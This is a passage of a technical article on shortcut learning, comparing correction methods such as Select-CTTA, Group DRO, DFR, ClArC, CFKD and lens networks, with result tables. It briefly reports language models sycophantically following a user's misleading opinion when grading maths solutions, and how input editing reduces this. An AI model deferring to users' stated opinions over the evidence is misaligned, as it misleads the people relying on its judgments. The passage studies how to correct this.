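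$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(\tau(x,s))$$

The weights $w_s$ add up to 1. As long as they don't depend on the shortcut value in the original input, neither does the prediction.

The simplest choice is to weight the copies equally. Suppose that in the training data 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men, and that the relevant parts of a biography suggest an 80% chance that the person is an attorney. A model that correctly combined this with gender would predict 98.7% for the male copy and 17.4% for the female one. The average is 58%, which is the same for both genders but well below 80%.

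Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights still rank the inputs in the right order, so they don't lower the AUC. Getting the probability right as well requires weights that reflect how common each gender was among training examples with the same relevant content. In the example, these weights are 77% and 23%, which bring the average back to 80%. Since users rarely have the training data, the researchers estimate the weights from the probability that the language model gives to each edited text. Their full method, Select-CTTA, uses these estimates if they pass three checks and equal weights otherwise.

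The table shows the average AUC on the tests with the reversed shortcut. The fine-tuned models in the table had learned to predict both the input text and the label.

| Method | Maths, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Cue removed from the input | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
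| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.792 |

Editing rescued the fine-tuned models and greatly reduced sycophancy in the others, but just deleting the user's opinion or the references to gender achieved most of the gain in AUC. These small models were also poor at grading maths solutions even without the misleading opinion, scoring only about 0.6.

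The method assumes that the user knows the shortcut and all its possible values, and that an editor can change it without changing anything relevant. This editing was easy when the shortcut was a sentence of opinion at the end of a prompt. For the biographies, Claude Opus rewrote the references to gender. The theory also requires that only the link between the shortcut and the label changes between training and use. Estimating the weights requires the probabilities of the input text, which many commercial services do not provide, but equal weights work without them.

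## Does removing shortcuts make models more reliable and easier to interpret?

Correcting a shortcut usually makes a model more accurate on data where the shortcut fails. The model becomes easier to interpret only if it then relies on the core feature, and better accuracy doesn't prove that it does. For example, a model that stops using the hospital tag on an X-ray may start using signs of disease in the lungs, or it may switch to another shortcut.

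### Methods of correction

The most direct approach is to change the data, either by painting over the tags or by balancing the dataset so that the tag no longer predicts the diagnosis. Balancing the 1,000 tagged X-rays would mean keeping 25 images from each of the four groups and discarding the other 900. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) avoids some of this waste by training the network on all the images and then retraining only its last layer on a small balanced set. Developers who use it assume that the earlier layers already detect the signs of disease and that the last layer just gives the tag too much weight.

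Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps all the images but minimises the average loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

In practice, the method increasingly emphasises groups with high losses as training proceeds. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, because the network can otherwise memorise a few dozen exceptions.

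Other methods build on explanations. In 2017, Ross and colleagues introduced a training penalty called Right for the Right Reasons. Someone marks the irrelevant pixels of each image with a mask $m$, which is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest. The network then minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

plus a general penalty on large weights. The second term penalises the network if changing the irrelevant pixels slightly would change its output.

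The ClArC methods (short for "class artifact compensation") use a concept vector $v$, the direction in the network's activations that represents the tag. P-ClArC removes each image's component along $v$ and substitutes the average for untagged images, $z$:

$$a'=(I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z$$

RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes along $v$.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new conflicting examples:

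1. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher who knows the task judges whether the correct label has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, developers add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. They retrain the classifier on the larger dataset.

For example, the generative model might add a tag to a healthy patient's X-ray, which changes the classifier's prediction to "diseased". A radiologist would still call the patient healthy, so the edited image becomes a new example of a healthy patient with a tag.

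### A lens that paints shortcuts out

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, automate the painting-over. They place a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens, $A$, decides how much of each pixel to replace, and the other, $R$, supplies the replacement. For an image $I$, the classifier receives

$$I'=A\cdot R+(1-A)\cdot I$$

The classifier learns to give the right answer while the lens learns to make it fail. The lens is penalized for changing more than a small share, $\rho$, of the image, so it does best by erasing small features that the classifier relies on heavily. The classifier also sees unaltered copies of the images during training. Without them, the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens had removed it, and the lens then stopped removing the shortcut.

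The researchers planted shortcuts in everyday photographs of ten classes and in photographs of geese and pelicans. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Photographs | Planted shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Ten classes | Colour of a dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Ten classes | Position of a dot | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Goose or pelican | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
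| Goose or pelican | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Goose or pelican | Watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens restored most of the lost accuracy for the dots and the logo, but much less for the watermark, which covered the whole picture. The lens also helps with interpretation because a person can compare each image before and after the change. When colour was the shortcut, the lens recoloured the dots, and when position was the shortcut, it replaced them with background. A heatmap might highlight the dot in both cases without showing whether its colour or position was the shortcut.

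The method assumes that shortcuts are smaller than core features, so a lens might erase a hairline fracture or a small tumour. The best value of $\rho$ for the position shortcut was 2.5%, about the size of the dot, but Müller and colleagues found this by testing on clean images, which a developer may not have.

They also applied the lens to a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, where it removed text and markers. Grad-CAM heatmaps then highlighted the lungs more and the corners less. But the researchers had no shortcut-free X-rays to test on, so they couldn't measure whether the classifier had become more reliable. A heatmap centred on the lungs also can't rule out that the classifier is using scanner traces within them.

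### Five methods with very few conflicting examples

In April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender of the Technical University of Berlin compared five correction methods on five image datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They wanted to imitate medical projects, which often have little data and strong spurious correlations.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut feature |
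|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast typical of one hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images (images set aside for choosing between models). In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label for 98% of each class, so each class had only eight conflicting images in training and two in validation. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, so only one group was this small. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, and its smallest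 group made up about 8% of 1,507 images.

Delzer and Bender trained one standard network on each dataset and applied every correction to it. The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones. The means in the last row are calculated from the study's figures.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
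|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
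| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It probably did best because it added new conflicting examples, while the other methods had only the same eight images per group. DFR retrained the last layer on 32 images for every dataset except Follicles. The network had usually memorised these images already, so they produced almost no error to learn from.

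Even CFKD left some models unreliable. Their worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on symmetric Squares but only 51.2% on symmetric Smiling. On asymmetric Camelyon17, average accuracy didn't change, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't find the cause, partly because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes expert knowledge.

The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, evaluated four edited versions of every image, which provides much more information than group labels do. DFR normally uses images that the network hasn't seen, and Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but the study used both to repair a finished network with that network's own training data. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it.

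The ranking may therefore change when conflicting examples are more common. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison on the full Waterbirds dataset, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 90.6%.

### Unreliable labels and unreliable choices

Every method in the study except CFKD needs labels that mark which images have the shortcut feature. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps, but the results were usable for only five of the nine datasets. On Squares, the labels were almost perfect. In one version of Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a conflicting group that actually had 10, and only 20% of its assignments were correct.

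Very small groups are hard for SpRAy to find because a handful of varied portraits may not produce similar heatmaps. Other unusual features can also stand out more than the shortcut. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped a few images with a black bar across them instead of separating the hospitals. In Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand on a map of the images. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

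The scarcity of conflicting examples also made it hard to choose between corrected models. Suppose a model guesses on conflicting images, so it gets each one right half the time. With two validation images in each of two conflicting groups, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 50 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score on these images is

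$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{50}\approx 0.96$$

The developer could easily choose that model and believe that the shortcut was gone.

The study has several examples of this problem. On Follicles, the researchers used validation scores to choose a P-ClArC model with 76.6% average group accuracy, when a slightly different setting would have given 81.1%. With SpRAy labels on the same dataset, the validation scores of RR-ClArC models had no meaningful relation to their test scores. Methods with many settings were affected most, because each extra setting is another chance to get a high validation score by luck.

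### Better accuracy without better grounds

A real gain in accuracy may not come from using the right evidence. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) showed this for models that answer questions about pictures. These models can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, a model can answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, because bananas are nearly always yellow. The study used a dataset called VQA-CPv2, where this shortcut fails because the common answers differ between training and testing.

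Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to solve the problem by training models to rely on the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. Both improved accuracy by eight or nine points. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong parts of the picture marked as relevant, and then with randomly chosen parts.

| Parts marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
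| Parts chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant parts | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random parts, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of marking were not statistically significant. A crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero worked about as well as HINT and SCR, with 48.9% accuracy, even when the researchers applied it to only 1% of the training data. HINT and SCR seem to have worked by making the models fit the training data less closely, which weakened their reliance on common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On another dataset, where the common answers were the same in training and testing, both methods lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

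They also checked how many correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the part of the picture that most affected the answer was among the three most relevant parts. Only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were. These shares were higher than with irrelevant or random markings, so the human guidance had some effect on which parts the models relied on. But it added nothing to accuracy, and a user who took the higher score as proof that the model now relied on the right parts would usually have been wrong.

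In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) replied that such tests are unfair to these methods. The models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw picture. The detector makes mistakes, and a model can't learn to use an object that is missing from its input. In the dataset they used, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant information. More than half of the objects marked as relevant were in roughly the right place but were the wrong objects.

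They added the missing information during training and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The best method, VisFIS, raised accuracy under shift from 62.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 6.3 points compared with 0.9 in the usual conditions. When the markings were based on location alone, so that some were wrong, it reached only 66.4%. Correct guidance therefore matters when the evidence is available. HINT and SCR gained less than two points each, so these results only partly support the methods that Shrestha and colleagues criticised. The results also depended on filling in the missing objects from human annotations that a working system wouldn't have.

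### Checking the grounds after correction

Ghosh and colleagues measured a network's accuracy on Waterbirds and identified the concepts it relied on. Logical rules extracted from the network showed that it used background concepts such as "forest". They then retrained it with extra layers designed to remove background information from its internal values, and extracted a new set of rules. Worst-group accuracy rose to 94.4%, average accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.0%, and the new rules no longer included background concepts.

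The absence of background concepts from the rules is only limited evidence that the correction removed the shortcut. The method lets a rule use a concept only if a classifier can detect that concept in the network's internal values with at least 70% accuracy. After the correction, every background concept fell below this threshold, so the rules could not have included the background even if the network still made some use of it. The drop in detectability and the rise in worst-group accuracy are better evidence that the shortcut was mostly gone.

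In the studies described earlier, Marks et al. and Achara et al. also found that worst-group accuracy rose as models relied less on gender or sex. Both teams knew what the shortcut was and could check for it directly.

### Training a model to have clean explanations

Right for the Right Reasons combines the two goals in one formula, but it can satisfy the formula without achieving either. Suppose the tag has a strength $t$, which is 0 in untagged images and 1 in tagged ones, and a model predicts disease with probability

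$$f(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(12t-6)}}$$

This model relies entirely on the tag. Its prediction rises from 0.25% without a tag to 99.75% with one. But the gradient is only about 0.03 at both $t=0$ and $t=1$, because the curve is almost flat there. The penalty squares this gradient, which makes it less than 0.001. Heatmaps of the gradient would also show almost nothing at the tag on every real image, so anyone using them to check the correction would conclude that it had worked.

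Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose a stricter penalty. It looks for the largest gradient that the model could have if someone changed the irrelevant pixels by up to a set amount, $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

In the example above, the gradient is 3 when the tag is at half strength, so the new penalty would detect the model's reliance on the tag if $\epsilon$ were slightly more than 0.5. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues use approximations. They report an average gain of 6% in accuracy over earlier methods of this kind, and found that masks for 20% of the training examples could be enough. The gain suggests that a penalty on explanations works better when it is harder for a model to satisfy the penalty while still relying on the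 shortcut.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, also warn that gradient-based explanations may not match what a model computes. Their alternative finds image regions whose removal would push the model towards a wrong class, blurs or fills in those regions, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. A network that recognises swans only by their heads would have to learn to use the neck and wings too. One large image model's accuracy rose by 5.7% on ordinary photographs and by 18% on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the same objects.

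This approach improves reliability without distinguishing shortcuts from core features. The swan's head is a core feature, and the model becomes more robust by not depending on it alone. But the model's decisions may then be harder to explain, because more features contribute to each one.

### Removing a feature can lower accuracy

Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy when the shortcut adds information about the label. Khani and Liang (2020) prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that accuracy can fall even when the core features fully determine the label.

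In their simplest example, there are two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a spurious feature $s$:

$$y=2z_1+2z_2,\qquad s=z_1+\alpha z_2$$

The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Many models fit this example perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without $s$, that model is $\hat y=2z_1$, with a sum of 4. With $s$, it is $\hat y=z_1+s$, with a sum of only 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ gives

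$$\hat y=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

The training example contains no information about $z_2$, so the model without $s$ ignores it. The model with $s$ gives it a weight of $\alpha$. Removing $s$ makes predictions worse if $\alpha$ is 1.5, which is close to the true weight of 2, but better if $\alpha$ is −3. Khani and Liang prove that using $s$ can help or hurt even when the dataset is balanced so that $s$ is statistically independent of the label in both training and test data.

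They also tested networks that predicted from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One network received an extra input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Photographs | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
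| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the earrings input lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, which would be worthwhile for most purposes. The network that kept the input was also fragile. Its accuracy fell to 66.7% when the input was set to the most misleading value for each photograph.

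The last column shows the results of robust self-training, which recovers most of the lost point. The network with the earrings input labels 50,000 new photographs, and a network without that input learns from both those labels and the original ones. In the linear theory, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one because it learns to estimate $s$ from the core features. Changing the earrings input can no longer affect its predictions, but it still uses the same spurious information in a less visible form. It would therefore be more reliable in one respect and harder to interpret. In the experiment, the new network's results for each group were closer to those of the network without earrings than to those of the old network, so it evidently didn't copy the old one completely.

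These losses are largest when data are scarce. In another experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew. With more examples, there are fewer features like $z_2$ that the training data contain no information about.

### One shortcut can replace another

When several features predict the label, removing one can increase the model's reliance on the others. Suppose an X-ray model has one training example, in which the signs of disease, the tag and a scanner trace each have a value of 1, and the correct output is 2. The smallest weights that fit are two-thirds for each feature. If developers remove the tag, the smallest weights for the remaining two features are 1 each. The model now relies 50% more on the signs of disease, but also 50% more on the scanner trace.

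Khani and Liang proved a general version of this result and found a small effect in the celebrity photographs. When they removed hair colour as a second spurious input, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.7% under the most misleading earrings values, and from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings but no lipstick. The effect is more obvious in the message classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, which switched to using the names of frequent posters after they removed the headers.

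CFKD could in principle correct several shortcuts at once, because it can generate different edits of the same image and the teacher doesn't need to know the shortcuts in advance. Delzer and Bender tested it on only one designated shortcut per dataset, but the black bars and background colours that SpRAy found suggest that some of the datasets contained others. So after each correction, developers should search for shortcuts again, not just check that the original one is gone.

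### When context is evidence

Some features are shortcuts for one class and useful evidence for another. Water in the background is irrelevant to whether a bird is a duck, but it is a core feature of a lake. In a model that recognises both, P-ClArC would suppress water for every class, whereas RR-ClArC can apply its penalty only to selected classes.

Detecting toxic comments is a harder case. Khani and Liang replaced identity words, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral marker, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments with the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. The model therefore flagged fewer harmless comments but let through more abuse aimed at gay people. Some sentences are insulting about one group and harmless about another, so the identity word can be part of what makes a comment toxic.

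But part of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping. The dataset labels "username is gay" as toxic, so a model can score well partly by copying the annotators' prejudices. Removing the identity words also made the model treat the groups more equally. The largest gap in accuracy between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among harmless ones.

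Developers can sometimes keep useful context without hiding it inside a single score. In the tagged X-rays, half the patients are diseased, and the tag and the signs make independent errors. A tag alone gives odds of disease of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19. Healthy-looking lungs give odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18. For a tagged patient with healthy-looking lungs, the combined odds are

$$19\times 0.176\approx 3.35$$

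which is a 77% chance of disease. A doctor who sees the two numbers separately knows that the tag is responsible for the high estimate. At a hospital where tags have nothing to do with disease, the doctor can replace the 19 with 1, and the estimate falls to 15%. This works only if the 0.18 comes from a model that has not already used the tag, so developers would still have to remove the shortcut from the model that reads the lungs.
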